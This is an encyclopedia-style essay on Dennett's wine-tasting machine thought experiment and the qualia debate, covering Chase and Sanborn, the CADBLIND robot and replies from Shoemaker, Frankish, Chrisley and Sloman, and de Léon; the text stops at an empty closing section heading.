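# Dennett's wine-tasting machine: does an expert discriminator lack qualia?

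## The machine and the property it is said to lack

The wine-tasting machine is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about qualia (singular: quale), the felt qualities of experience, such as how a wine tastes to the person drinking it or how a glass of milk looks to someone at sunset. Some philosophers have thought that qualia are a permanent obstacle to any purely scientific account of the mind. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the machine to make that conviction explicit, and spent the rest of the paper attacking it.

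The title "Quining Qualia" is ironic. A satirical dictionary of philosophers' names that Dennett edited defines "to quine" as to deny resolutely "the existence or importance of something real or significant", and he knew that most readers would see a denial of qualia that way. He read the first version of the paper to an audience in London in November 1978 and published the fourth a decade later.

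Dennett asked whether Gallo Brothers, the Californian winemakers, could replace their human tasters with a machine. He thought the technology of the day was probably good enough to build an "expert system" for classifying wine and controlling its quality. Chemists knew enough to build transducers, devices that turn a chemical stimulus into a signal, to replace the taste buds and the nose. A delicate sense of colour might be harder to engineer. A program would then use the signals to classify, evaluate and describe the wine. Someone would pour a sample into a funnel, and after some minutes or hours the system would type out a chemical assay and a connoisseur's remark, such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina".

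Dennett allows that such a machine might well do better than people on every reasonable test of accuracy and consistency the winemakers could devise. He explains in an endnote that he concedes this less because he thinks highly of the technology than because he has a low opinion of human tasters. He then describes the intuition that no increase in sensitivity or discrimination would give the machine what we have, and enjoy, when we taste a wine. On this view, the machine's internal states could carry any information and play any role, and still none of them would be special in the way that qualia are. Dennett does not hold this view himself, and he tells readers who share the intuition that they believe in qualia in the very sense he is "targeting for demolition".

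Dennett calls a story of this kind an "intuition pump", a thought experiment meant to draw out an intuition rather than formally prove a conclusion. He introduced the term in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), a reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols. In a later account, printed in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett says he first meant the term as an insult but came to think that intuition pumps are useful when used well, as long as people remember that "they're not arguments, they're stories".

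*Quining Qualia* contains fifteen intuition pumps, and the wine machine is the second. Dennett uses them because rigorous arguments need well-defined materials, and he thinks the everyday notion of qualia is too confused to refute formally. In the first pump, Dennett, whom the smell of cauliflower makes faintly sick, watches someone eat it with relish and supposes that it must taste different to that person. By his account, this harmless-sounding thought already contains "the big mistake", the assumption that one could strip away whatever surrounds a taste (its causes, the liking or loathing, what the eater goes on to do and believe) and find the taste itself left over. The wine machine presents the reverse case, in which the classifying and commenting are all present and the reader is sure that this supposed leftover taste is missing.

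Dennett says at the start that both stories "mislead us and should be discarded", and that the rest of the paper is meant to show why. He uses four more intuition pumps to sharpen a paradox in the traditional idea of qualia, then tries to make that idea less compelling with another six. One of the six concerns the coffee tasters Chase and Sanborn, who no longer like the coffee they once loved and disagree about what has changed. He then discusses some real disorders of colour vision, and uses three final pumps to introduce the concepts he would put in place of qualia.

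Dennett uses the wine-tasting machine to identify a belief, and the reader's verdict on the machine is the evidence that the reader holds that belief. He is not defending the machine or arguing that anything which discriminates wines so well must really taste them. If his later arguments succeed, they show that one particular kind of property does not separate the taster from the machine, because the taster lacks it too, though other things may still separate them.

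### Four features

Dennett draws from the philosophical tradition four features that qualia are supposed to have, and he attacks properties that have all four.

Qualia are ineffable. However fully a taster describes the wine's cherries, soft tannins and short finish, a listener will still not know exactly how it tastes to her. Qualia are also intrinsic, which means that an experience has them in itself and not through its relations to other things or its effects on them. On this view, the wine would taste the same to her even if she had not gone on to like it, name it or drink more. Philosophers have traditionally tended to add that qualia are simple, with no parts to analyse. This would help to explain why they are ineffable, since there would be no parts to describe.

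Qualia are also private. Two judges may drink from one bottle, award the same score and choose the same adjectives, but no comparison of their notes or nervous systems could establish that the wine tastes the same to both. Finally, each person apprehends her own qualia directly. A taster knows how the wine tastes to her by drinking it, without instruments or inference. Dennett quotes several philosophers' phrases for this direct acquaintance and puts "whatever that means" after each.

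With the property defined in this way, the machine's successes cannot show that it has qualia. Suppose the winery runs a thousand blind tastings and the machine never confuses two vintages. Every trial records a relation between a sample and a response, and an intrinsic property does not consist in such relations. Tracing the machine's circuits would not help either, because a private property cannot be checked from outside. On the traditional view, as Dennett describes it, the tests that the machine passes cannot detect the property. The verdict that the machine lacks qualia therefore does not depend on any fact about its sensors or software.

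The same reasoning applies to the human taster. Her results in a blind tasting are also only responses to samples, and a scan of her brain is also a check from outside. Only direct apprehension still sets her apart from the machine, because she seems to know from her own case that the taste is there. Dennett challenges this feature with his example of Chase and Sanborn.

Dennett accepts that people taste wine, that conscious experience is real, and that it has properties. He also grants that when a Pinot strikes someone as velvety and not thin, this is true because of some property of something happening in that person at the time. But he denies that any such property is special in the ways that qualia are meant to be. One could keep the word "qualia" for whatever the real properties turn out to be, but he compares this to a biologist using "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force,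 as a name for DNA. He thinks it is better to say that there are no qualia. This is eliminativism about qualia, the view that nothing fits the concept and that we should drop it. He admits in an endnote that the choice between dropping a concept and redefining it is often more a matter of tactics than of doctrine.

How startling it is to deny that qualia exist therefore depends on what "qualia" means. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, distinguishes four uses of the word and counts Dennett's as the most restricted. A philosopher can reject qualia in that sense and still accept them in the broad sense of what an experience is like for its subject. Defenders of qualia have emphasized these milder definitions. In *Science as Intuition Pump*, Williams and Barwich (2025) read Dennett and his critics as agreeing that experience seems to have private and ineffable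 qualities, but disagreeing about what a theory should infer from how it seems.

### The retelling of 1991

Dennett told the story again in the second chapter of *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Much of the wording is the same, down to the Pinot, but he replaces Gallo Brothers with "a winery" and describes the technology as "almost" within existing bounds, where in 1988 he had written "probably". He also says more about colour, where he thinks matching human delicacy and idiosyncrasy would be a great technical challenge. He no longer uses the word "qualia" in the passage. The machine now seems to lack appreciation instead, and he uses the story to support a different conclusion.

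That conclusion, which Dennett presents as tempting but rejects, is that minds contain "mind stuff", something other than the matter of the brain. The chapter gives four reasons for believing in it. When you imagine a purple cow, nothing in your skull turns purple, so something else seems to carry the colour. There also seems to be an "I" that does the thinking, and no part of the brain looks fit to be that "I". Moral responsibility seems to need a conscious agent behind the body's movements, since we do not blame sleepwalkers. Finally, a machine can analyse a Pinot without caring about it, so appreciating wine seems to require something that no machine has. Dennett objects that mind stuff would have to move the matter of the brain without having any physical energy. He does not claim to have a conclusive proof against dualism, but he regards accepting it as giving up on an explanation.

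Directly after describing the machine, Dennett asks a question he had not asked in 1988: "Is this in fact so obvious?" He reports the functionalist's answer. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) entry gives pain as a deliberately crude example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, make it wince, and make it believe its body has been harmed and want the state to end. On this view, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of silicon or neurons.

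Dennett has the functionalist say that reproducing the entire "functional structure" of a wine taster's cognitive system, including memory, goals and innate aversions, would also reproduce the enjoyment, the delight and the savouring. An artificial heart need not be made of living tissue, and in principle neither need an artificial brain. Dennett concedes that this sounds outrageous at first, but says the book will defend a version of it. He also notes that the obvious reply, that the brain is itself a kind of machine, can backfire. Someone already convinced that no machine appreciates anything may conclude that the brain does not do the appreciating either, and so return to mind stuff.

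### Two machines

The functionalist's answer is about a functional duplicate of a taster, not the simple wine machine that Dennett described in 1988. The simple machine has a funnel, chemical sensors and a program that classifies, evaluates and describes wines. A functional duplicate reproduces the whole causal organisation of a taster's mind: what she remembers, what she wants, what disgusts her, and how these affect one another and what she does next. The simple wine machine might match her scores and even her prose, but that would not mean it matched her mind's organisation. Similarly, two computers can always give the same product for the same pair of numbers while running different programs, an illustration that Tye uses for a related point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

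Functionalists have their own reasons to insist on this. Their view grew partly out of the failure of behaviourism, which tried to define mental states in terms of dispositions to behave. A standard objection, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that a skilled actor can perfect the behaviour of someone in pain without feeling any. A functionalist can therefore consistently say that the simple wine machine enjoys nothing, because it produces the words of a person who enjoys wine but has almost none of the states that lead a person to say them.

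In a later passage of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes a robot that compares a colour in front of its camera with one in its memory. He says that there is no qualitative difference between its performance and ours, then recalls the wine machine and says that the sort of difference people imagine between any machine and any human experiencer does not exist. He expects lovers of qualia to protest that the robot has no qualia, and he replies that if the robot has none, neither do we. He is denying that humans have an extra ingredient, not claiming that the wine machine has experiences like ours. He does accept a "vast difference in dispositional complexity", meaning that the robot's simple stock of colours lacks our associations and built-in biases. His view therefore allows that a simple wine machine enjoys nothing.

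Dennett's 1988 wording obscures the difference between the two machines. It asks the reader to imagine the simple wine machine becoming more "sensitive" and "discriminating", which improves it in only one respect, and then says that it would lack qualia whatever functional properties it had. That second claim also covers the functional duplicate, though the story has not prepared the reader for it. Extra sensitivity does not give the machine thirst, a memory of the bottle it shared last summer, or a dread of corked wine. A reader who feels that the machine tastes nothing may be responding to those absences, and need not believe in any ineffable, intrinsic property. Dennett is therefore too quick to say that everyone who shares the intuition believes in the qualia he is attacking, though this is true of people who think the machine would lack qualia whatever its functional properties.

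Dennett's own method can be used to tell which version someone holds. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* describes how he recommends "turning the knobs" of a thought experiment, changing its details to see whether the intuition survives. Here the knobs are memory, goals and aversions. Some people will turn all of them up, arrive at the functional duplicate, and still feel certain that it tastes nothing. Philosophers call this supposed possibility absent qualia. In the best-known thought experiment about it, Ned Block's, a billion people with two-way radios reproduce the causal organisation of a single brain. Whether the duplicate must taste the wine is a question for cases like Block's, where all the organisation is present by stipulation. The simple wine machine lacks too much of that organisation to settle it.

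## Dennett's argument that nothing of the kind is missing

Dennett argues mostly through stories and never lists his premises, but his reasoning about the wine machine comes down to this:

1. The machine is missing qualia only if human tasters have them.
2. A property is a quale only if it is ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known.
3. Nothing in human tasting has all four of these features.
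4. Therefore the machine is missing nothing of that kind.

The first premise depends on the meaning of "missing". If human tasters have no qualia, then lacking qualia does not distinguish the machine from the taster it replaced. This holds for both the simple wine machine and a functional duplicate, because the argument depends only on a claim about human tasters.

Some philosophers reject the second premise because they have a milder notion of qualia. Sydney Shoemaker defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features by which sense experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asks which features those are. His visual states resemble and differ from one another in their physiology, but Shoemaker excludes physiology because introspection does not reveal it. Dennett can notice by introspection that some of his visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, so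 he asks whether that tendency is a phenomenal property. He suspects that anyone who says no is falling back on the old idea of ineffable, private, directly known qualities. This suspicion does not prove that every milder definition must fail. Dennett says he wants to shift the burden of proof, so that people who appeal to private, subjective properties first have to show that they are not making a mistake.

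Most of the 1988 paper supports the third premise. Dennett has to show only that no property has all four features at once, and his central argument is that a taste cannot be both intrinsic and directly known by the taster. He then gives ordinary explanations of why tastes seem ineffable and private.

### Chase and Sanborn

To explore whether other people see the same colours as we do, Dennett imagines a device that feeds your visual experience into his brain through a cable. He reports that the sky is yellow and the grass red, which seems to prove that your qualia differ from his. Then a technician turns the plug around, and he reports that the sky is blue. The technician could work out which way the plug should go only by matching the two people's reports, which were the only evidence anyone had to begin with. Philosophers who wanted a better test compared one person's qualia at different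 times, since she would surely notice if they changed.

Dennett answers that idea with the story of Chase and Sanborn, two tasters at Maxwell House whose job is to keep the coffee tasting the same year after year. After six years Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys it. He says the coffee tastes just as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn has stopped liking the coffee too, but he insists that his standards have not changed. He says the coffee tastes different to him now because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some later part of his perceptual machinery, and that he would still love the original taste.

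Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering, like someone who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than he remembers. That person's standard of what counts as large grew as he did, but his memory of the desks did not adjust. Each man's qualia and standards may also both have changed a little.

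A made-up formula makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose a taster's liking for the coffee equals his tolerance minus its bitterness, where "bitterness" stands for how the coffee tastes to him and "tolerance" for his standards.

| | Tolerance | Bitterness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both men at the start | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Sanborn's account of himself | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Chase's account of himself | 3 | 4 | −1 |
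| A mixture of the two | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Each man can tell that his liking has gone from +1 to −1. On Dennett's view, introspection gives him only this result, which fits all of the last three rows. Chase will object that he notices the bitterness is still 4 when he sips the coffee, rather than inferring it from his dislike. But to know that it is *still* 4, he must compare it with his memory of coffee he drank six years ago, and that memory may have changed too. Dennett adds that recognising a taste as the old one is itself a reaction to it, so Chase cannot use this recognition to show that he has separated the taste from his reactions.

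Chase might insist that he can't be wrong about how it is with him right now. Dennett replies that if nothing follows from this knowledge, not even whether Chase is in Sanborn's situation, there is little point in claiming it. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. Chase might say instead that judging a taste to be the same makes it the same, just as Dostoevsky made Raskolnikov's hair light brown by writing that it was. Nobody asks how Dostoevsky knows the colour. But this would make qualia something like fictions, and people who believe in qualia want them to be facts.

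The story of Chase and Sanborn is about changes over years, so it does not by itself show that a person can be mistaken about an experience she is having now. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish, 2025) gives more relevant evidence from vision. People tend to think they see their whole visual field in rich detail. But if they fix their gaze on one point while someone holds up objects at the edge of their view, they find it hard to identify the objects or name their colours. Frankish concludes that people have false beliefs about their own visual experience, because they mistake information they could get by moving their eyes for information they already have. However, someone could be wrong about how much detail an experience contains and still be right about how one mouthful of coffee tastes.

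### What outside tests can and cannot settle

Dennett concedes that other people could sometimes find out what had happened to Chase and Sanborn. If Chase could not reidentify coffees in blind tastings with only minutes between sips, nobody should trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If he did very well and knew a lot about styles of coffee, that would support his claim to have become more sophisticated. Physiologists might find damage early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, which would support his story. Dennett compares this to the discovery, from recordings, that neurons fairly early in the visual pathway respond to illusory outlines as they do to real edges. Many researchers had thought that the brain adds these outlines at a late, judgement-like stage.

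With the numbers above, such tests might distinguish Sanborn's 5 − 6 from Chase's 3 − 4. They would have much more trouble distinguishing Chase's 3 − 4 from 3.2 − 4.2, where his standards have fallen slightly less than he thinks and the taste has changed slightly. Every behavioural test relies on what the taster does, which reflects both factors together. If Chase now took longer to answer, he might be adjusting to a changed taste or thinking harder about whether he liked it.

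Even so, Dennett thinks the outsiders would generally have better evidence than Chase does. He compares Chase to someone who feels feverish but has not taken his temperature. The condition is in his own body, but he can't tell from that whether he has a fever. Chase can say with confidence that he used to like the coffee and no longer does. But Dennett says his opinion about which factor has changed is a guess until he runs on himself the tests that others would run. A guess is not direct knowledge, but it does not follow that there is nothing for Chase to be wrong about, as defenders of qualia emphasize.

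Dennett also imagines surgeons rewiring Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. At first the change shows in what he chooses to eat, but he gradually adapts until no test of his behaviour or speech can distinguish him from his old self. Even if physiologists discovered that he adapted through a change in how he compares present tastes with remembered ones, there would still be two ways to describe his experience. Sugar may still produce the wrong quale, which he no longer notices because his memories of sweetness have shifted to match. Or the comparison with memory may come before the quale, so that sugar now produces the same quale as it did before the operation. According to Dennett, the physiologists could not tell from their results, however detailed, whether the quale comes before or after the comparison with memory. Chase could not tell them either, since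 everything would seem normal to him on either description.

The weak point here is the claim that no amount of physiology would help, because a good theory of consciousness might give scientists an independent reason to say that the taste becomes conscious at a particular stage. In *Qualia Disqualified*, chapter 12 of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett gives a reason to think there is no such stage. On his "Multiple Drafts" model, many parts of the brain process a stimulus at once and partly independently, and the results never come together in a central place to be experienced. If so, nobody can divide the process into the experience and all the reactions to it. This makes the argument stronger than it was in 1988, but also makes it depend on a theory of the brain that a believer in qualia need not accept.

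Dennett also points to real people who adapted to a reversal of the senses. In experiments going back to the 1890s, volunteers wore goggles that turned the visual scene upside down. Many adapted well after several days, and two subjects of the psychologist Ivo Kohler skied and cycled through traffic in their goggles. Had their visual world turned the right way up again, or had they got used to an upside-down one? Dennett says that the more fully they had adapted, the more they dismissed this question as improper or unanswerable. He thinks the question about Chase's sugar is like this. A defender of qualia can answer that "upright" describes how a scene relates to the body and its movements, and that sweetness does not seem to be such a relation.

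### Is the liking part of the taste?

Chase's wife thinks his whole story is silly, because adding dislike changes the experience. Dennett develops her thought by asking which taste people mean when they call beer an acquired taste. He imagines an experienced beer drinker answering that nobody could like the taste of the first sip. If beer still tasted like that to him, the drinker says, he would have given it up, and if his first sip had tasted like his latest one, he would have loved it at once. On this view, if he has come to enjoy beer, its taste to him must have changed.

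Chase now has to choose what counts as the taste. If he leaves out his likes and dislikes, the taste in the numerical example is the bitterness alone, and he has just learned that he does not know directly whether that has changed. If he includes them, he knows that the taste has changed, but it then depends on his tolerance as well as on the bitterness. That makes it partly a matter of how he reacts, so it is no longer intrinsic. Dennett calls this the heart of his case. He expects many readers to be unable to say which of the two they had in mind, and takes that as a sign that the everyday idea of a taste is confused.

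Dennett applies the same choice to himself. Someone offers him a pill and promises that cauliflower will taste exactly as it always has, except that he will like it. He wonders whether that is a contradiction, but supposes that the pill works. The cauliflower does not taste of chocolate cake, so in a way the taste is the same, yet the experience is so different that he resists calling it the same taste. He cannot tell from the experience whether he has changed in the way Chase describes or in the way Sanborn describes.

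Dennett has another reason to distrust the feeling that tastes are intrinsic. The chemical phenol-thio-urea is very bitter to some people and as tasteless as water to others, and the difference is genetic. A government that controlled who had children could in principle make it bitter or tasteless to everyone without changing the chemical. Its bitterness is therefore a relation between the chemical and the people who taste it, although it seems to belong to the chemical alone. Dennett thinks that people who learn this tend to assume something must still be intrinsic, so they locate the intrinsic quality in the taster's head instead. He asks why the effect in the head should not be relational too. He adds that philosophers have never agreed on a definition of "intrinsic", and that David Lewis tried to find one and admitted that he had failed.

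This argument is a serious challenge to anyone who holds that qualia have all four features together. It is less effective against someone who says that a taste has an intrinsic quality which the drinker knows imperfectly. Dennett allowed in 1991 that there might be a real difference between two beer drinkers. Training may have changed how one of them discriminates flavours, while the other discriminates as before but evaluates the results differently. This is very close to the difference between bitterness and tolerance in the example. But both are patterns of reaction that scientists could investigate, and Dennett says that rescuing the drinkers' claims in this way would mean destroying qualia to save them.

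### Hard to describe, but open to test

Dennett denies that tastes are ineffable, so he has to explain why nobody can describe them fully. He uses the example of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were executed for spying for the Soviet Union. They tore a Jell-O box in half and gave the pieces to two contacts so that the contacts could recognise each other. The torn edge was so intricate that hardly anyone could have forged a match, whereas a straight razor cut would have been easy to copy. Each half works as a detector for one particular shape, and the only practical way to specify that shape is to hold up the half and say "the shape that fits this".

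Dennett thinks people do something similar when they seem to point inwardly at a taste. A taster who cannot describe a Pinot's flavour can still refer to it as the property her palate responds to in that way. Her palate responds to a complicated mixture and her vocabulary is far coarser than her palate, so the flavour is ineffable in practice, for much the same reason as the torn edge. In the 1991 retelling, Dennett imagines an impostor with a perfect copy of one half of the box. The Rosenbergs say this is impossible, and the impostor replies that it was only difficult, given all the information.

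Dennett explains privacy in the same way. One taster's palate may group or separate wines in a way that no other palate does, and in that sense her tastes are her own. But other people can discover her pattern by giving her enough samples under enough different conditions, and they can compare it with someone else's. He thinks a person who wonders whether another taster's "velvety" is the same as hers can coherently be asking only whether their patterns match.

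Dennett suggests an experiment with a guitar to explain why experiences also seem simple. A listener plucks the open bass string, and the sound may well seem to be a single, indescribably guitar-like thing. The listener plucks it again while lightly touching it over the octave fret, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When the listener plucks the open string a third time, the higher note is plainly audible inside the lower one, and the listener can describe as two sounds what had seemed to be one. But the overtones were there the first time, and the listener was already responding to them, since they made the string sound like a guitar and not a lute.

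A wine taster's education does this more slowly. She learns to name the components of flavours that once seemed simple, and to distinguish wines that used to taste the same. There is always a limit to what she can pick out and describe, but Dennett argues that because the limit moves with training, it gives no reason to believe in flavours that are indescribable in themselves. This explains well why tastes would seem simple and ineffable even if there were no qualia, but it does not rule out a further quality that no training would reveal. To rule that out, Dennett relies on his earlier argument that the taster would not know such a quality directly.

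### The robot and the wine taster

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett introduces the colour-comparing robot, CADBLIND, as a design aid for blind engineers. An ordinary computer-aided design program draws an object on a screen, and a second machine watches the screen through a camera and answers questions about the object, such as whether a red mark would be visible through a certain hole. Dennett wants to show that a system can use images to answer questions without displaying them to an inner viewer. He says that people are not built like this machine and that he is not claiming it is conscious.

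Dennett returns to CADBLIND when he discusses qualia. He asks readers to decide from memory whether the red of Santa Claus's suit is deeper than the red of the American flag. Most people feel that they call up the two colours and look at them. CADBLIND has the flag's red stored as number 163. When shown a picture of Santa Claus, it registers the suit as 172, subtracts 163, and interprets the difference of 9 as meaning that Santa's red is somewhat deeper. Nothing inside it turns red, and Dennett says the same is true of the person. Both have discriminative states, internal states that let them respond differently to different stimuli, and neither has access to how it makes the comparison.

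Dennett concludes from this comparison that people and machines, including the wine machine, differ vastly in the complexity of their dispositions but not in kind. He denies qualia to both, so he does not need a felt redness to explain the difference between them. On his view, the wine taster differs from the machine in everything she can discriminate, remember and want that it cannot, and this difference can be enormous without any qualia.

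In *Living on the Edge*, a reply to critics of the book, Dennett (1993) confirmed that he meant this about people too. He discussed blindsight, in which people with brain damage say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess correctly about simple things shown there. The philosopher Michael Lockwood had summarised Dennett's position as the view that normal sight differs from blindsight only in degree, with much more confidence and much finer discrimination. Dennett answered "Exactly" to this summary, though Lockwood found the view hard to believe.

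Dennett is even blunter elsewhere in the book, where he writes "We're all zombies". A zombie is a being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no consciousness. He added a footnote saying that it would be desperately dishonest to quote the remark out of context. In context, he means that nobody is conscious in the mysterious way that qualia are supposed to require. He still accepts that people and machines can differ physically inside in ways that never affect what they do. An engineer could make all of CADBLIND's colour numbers negative and, with suitable adjustments, it would answer every question as before, though the voltages in its memory would be different. But those voltages are not private, since anyone with the right instrument could measure them, nor are they directly known, since CADBLIND itself might have no way of detecting the change.

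## Replies from defenders of qualia

Defenders of qualia have mostly answered Dennett's general argument about human tasters rather than discussing the wine machine. Some say that he defines qualia too strictly. Others accept much of his definition but deny that he has shown that human tasting lacks such properties. The best-known arguments about artificial minds concern functional duplicates, which have far more in common with a human taster than Dennett's funnel and program do. One of these arguments concludes that the duplicate would experience the taste of the wine.

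### A weaker definition

Dennett's second premise requires a quale to have all four features, but Sydney Shoemaker's milder definition does not. Shoemaker defines qualia in terms of qualitative resemblance between experiences, which he contrasts with resemblance in what the experiences represent. Two sips of Pinot might both represent the wine as sour and still differ in how the sourness feels. The definition does not require that the taster could never describe how it feels, or that nobody else could find out.

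Dennett suspects that Shoemaker's word "phenomenal" brings back the old private, directly known qualities. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, makes a similar complaint about the whole vocabulary. He argues that philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another, so someone who does not already understand one of them gets no help from the rest.

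One way out of this circle is to define phenomenal consciousness by example. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel gives sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams as positive examples. His negative examples include the release of growth hormone and knowledge that a person has but is not using. Phenomenal consciousness is the property that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. Schwitzgebel argues that someone can accept this definition without believing that experience is private, simple or impossible to explain. The taste of a Pinot would clearly be a positive example. But the method works only if the positive examples share one obvious property, and Dennett told the story of the beer drinker, who could not say whether his liking was part of the taste, to make people doubt that they have any one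 property in mind.

De Léon (1997), in *The Qualities of Qualia*, points out that Dennett gives no general argument that every milder notion must turn into the four-feature one. Dennett criticises only Shoemaker's version. He also begins his paper by explaining qualia as "the ways things seem to us", and de Léon thinks people have that idea long before a philosopher takes them through thought experiments. If so, the four features are a later theory about how things seem, and things could still seem some way to us even if that theory were wrong.

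Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, make the logical point behind this explicit. They separate two claims:

- Nothing has all the properties that believers in qualia take to be essential to qualia.
- Qualia do not exist.

Eliminativists often move from the claim that people are wrong about qualia to the claim that qualia do not exist, without defending the step. Chrisley and Sloman think the first claim may be true and the second false, because people can be badly wrong about something that exists. The ancients had false beliefs about gold, but they were still talking about gold. Similarly, a taster may be wrong to think that the taste of her wine is intrinsic and private, and there may still be a taste that she is wrong about. Chrisley and Sloman compare this to the difference between an illusion, in which someone sees a real object as other than it is,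 and a hallucination, in which there is no object. On their view, introspection gives people an illusion about qualia. An eliminativist has to say that it is more like a hallucination, and then explain how anyone could hallucinate without being conscious.

Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of the internal states that lead certain systems to think and talk about qualia. These systems can attend to the intermediate stages of their own sensory processing, so they can tell a change in the world from a change they caused themselves, for instance by screwing up their eyes. The internal states are states of a "virtual machine", meaning that they belong to the information processing and not directly to the hardware. They seem intrinsic, private and ineffable to the system because it has limited information about them.

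The obvious objection is that this changes the subject. Chrisley and Sloman answer with a causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever causes and regulates people's use of it, even if they describe that thing wrongly. Dennett (1994) had already given a reason to doubt that this works for every word. In *Get Real*, a reply to fourteen essays on his work, he compares "water" with "dust". Scientists could discover what water was because people had been using the word for a single kind of stuff, but dust has no hidden nature to discover. He thinks many everyday words for the mind are meant to be like "water" but do not pick out a single kind of thing. The definition of qualia alone cannot settle what causes people to talk about them. If that talk has one main family of causes in the brain, Chrisley and Sloman have a good case for keeping the word. If the causes are a mix of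 unrelated things, keeping it is a matter of policy, as Dennett says.

Keith Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, attacks the weaker concept of qualia. He calls the traditional notion "classic" qualia and the weaker one "diet" qualia. Diet qualia are supposed to be just the subjective feel of an experience, whether or not that feel turns out to be intrinsic, ineffable and private. He also defines "zero" qualia as whatever properties of an experience dispose a person to judge that it has classic qualia. A taster with only zero qualia would be convinced that her Pinot had an indescribable inner taste, even if there were no such taste. Diet qualia have to be more than zero qualia, or the believer in them has conceded the argument. If the extra part is a feel that goes beyond any disposition to judge, Frankish cannot see what it could be except the intrinsic, ineffable quality of classic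 qualia.

A defender may answer that diet qualia only *seem* to be intrinsic and private. Frankish replies that "seem" is ambiguous. If it means that diet qualia dispose us to judge that they are intrinsic and private, then they are zero qualia. If it means something more, he asks again what that is. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that no position in between is tenable, although he rejects Frankish's physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

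Frankish's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who defends a felt taste that is more than a disposition to judge but less than the classic quale. Still, his inability to say what the feel is does not show that the idea is empty. People cannot define redness for a blind listener either, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that is a fault in the idea or just how such ideas work. The argument is less of a challenge to Chrisley and Sloman, who use "qualia" for the properties that cause people to talk about qualia. That is very nearly Frankish's description of zero qualia, so they and Frankish may agree about what is going on in a wine taster and disagree mainly about whether to call it a quale.

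### Facts that nobody can establish

Dennett's third premise, that nothing in human tasting has all four features, relies on Chase being unable to tell whether his coffee tastes the same as it did six years ago. De Léon, who defends the traditional notion of qualia with all its features, accepts that Chase may be unable to tell, but says there is still a fact about what happened, since either the taste changed or something else in Chase did. He also thinks Dennett has misunderstood what it means to know a quale directly. For De Léon, it means that Chase is aware of the present taste without inferring it, which doesn't require him to be able to compare it infallibly with a taste he only remembers.

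De Léon suspects that Dennett rejects this answer because he leans towards verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningful only if some possible observation could settle it. Critics have often made this charge, and they have a point. A claim can be true even if nobody can find out whether it is. For example, a vineyard had either an odd or an even number of leaves on a particular morning in 1700, though nobody will ever know which.

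Dennett's better defence is that being conscious consists in a content's effects within the brain on memory, speech and what the person does next, so there can be no facts about consciousness that lack such effects. *Get Real* compares consciousness to fame. It makes no sense to say that a man achieved fame although he commanded no attention and all memory of him vanished when he died, because being famous consists in having certain effects on other people. The leaves in a vineyard do not consist in their effects on observers, so a person can hold this view of consciousness and still accept that there are facts about the leaves that nobody can verify. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick, whom Dennett is partly answering, holds that there can be facts about experiences too brief to produce a belief or a report. He would presumably deny that experience is anything like fame, and the comparison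 gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

*Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997) notes that in *Consciousness Explained* Dennett denies that anyone can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they are. He mocks the alternative as "the bizarre category of the objectively subjective". But his position seems to have the awkward consequence that people's reports of their experience are infallible after all. A defender of qualia who says that Chase may be wrong about how his coffee tastes claims less for introspection, in this respect, than Dennett does.

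Defenders face a harder question about what the hidden fact would explain. Dennett puts this question to Eric Lormand, one of the fourteen critics, and says he would be satisfied with a very small answer, such as "It explains my unshakable belief that I've got qualia!" But by Dennett's account, Lormand grants that somebody could have the belief without the qualia. In that case, Chase's conviction that the coffee has a certain inner taste would not prove that it has one.

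Qualia can still help explain a taster's beliefs even if those beliefs can be mistaken. Someone can believe that the kitchen is on fire when it isn't, but a fire is still usually the best explanation of the belief. A defender can likewise say that a taster normally believes her wine has a felt taste because it does. Whether to accept this depends on whether there is an equally good explanation without qualia, and Dennett offers parts of one with the torn Jell-O box and the guitar string. But if the taste causes the taster's beliefs, scientists could in principle trace those beliefs back to it. It would then be hard to maintain that nobody could ever establish the fact about Chase. A quale that made no difference to his beliefs could stay hidden, but it would explain nothing about what he thinks or says.

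Joseph Levine, another critic, admits that he cannot say how a person comes to know about her own experiences. To explain how information about an experience reaches her knowledge of it, he would first need to understand how the brain produces the experience, and he thinks nobody yet does. Dennett replies that there is no place in the brain where a knower waits for this information, and that the knower is made up of the same processes Levine wants her to be informed about. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) also attacks the link between having an experience and knowing about it. He says that realists combine an experience with the subject's awareness of what it is like, and he argues that each of four ways to spell this out is incoherent. Levine could accept that he has no account of the link and still say that he knows there is one, because he is tasting something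 now.

### The taste as something to be explained

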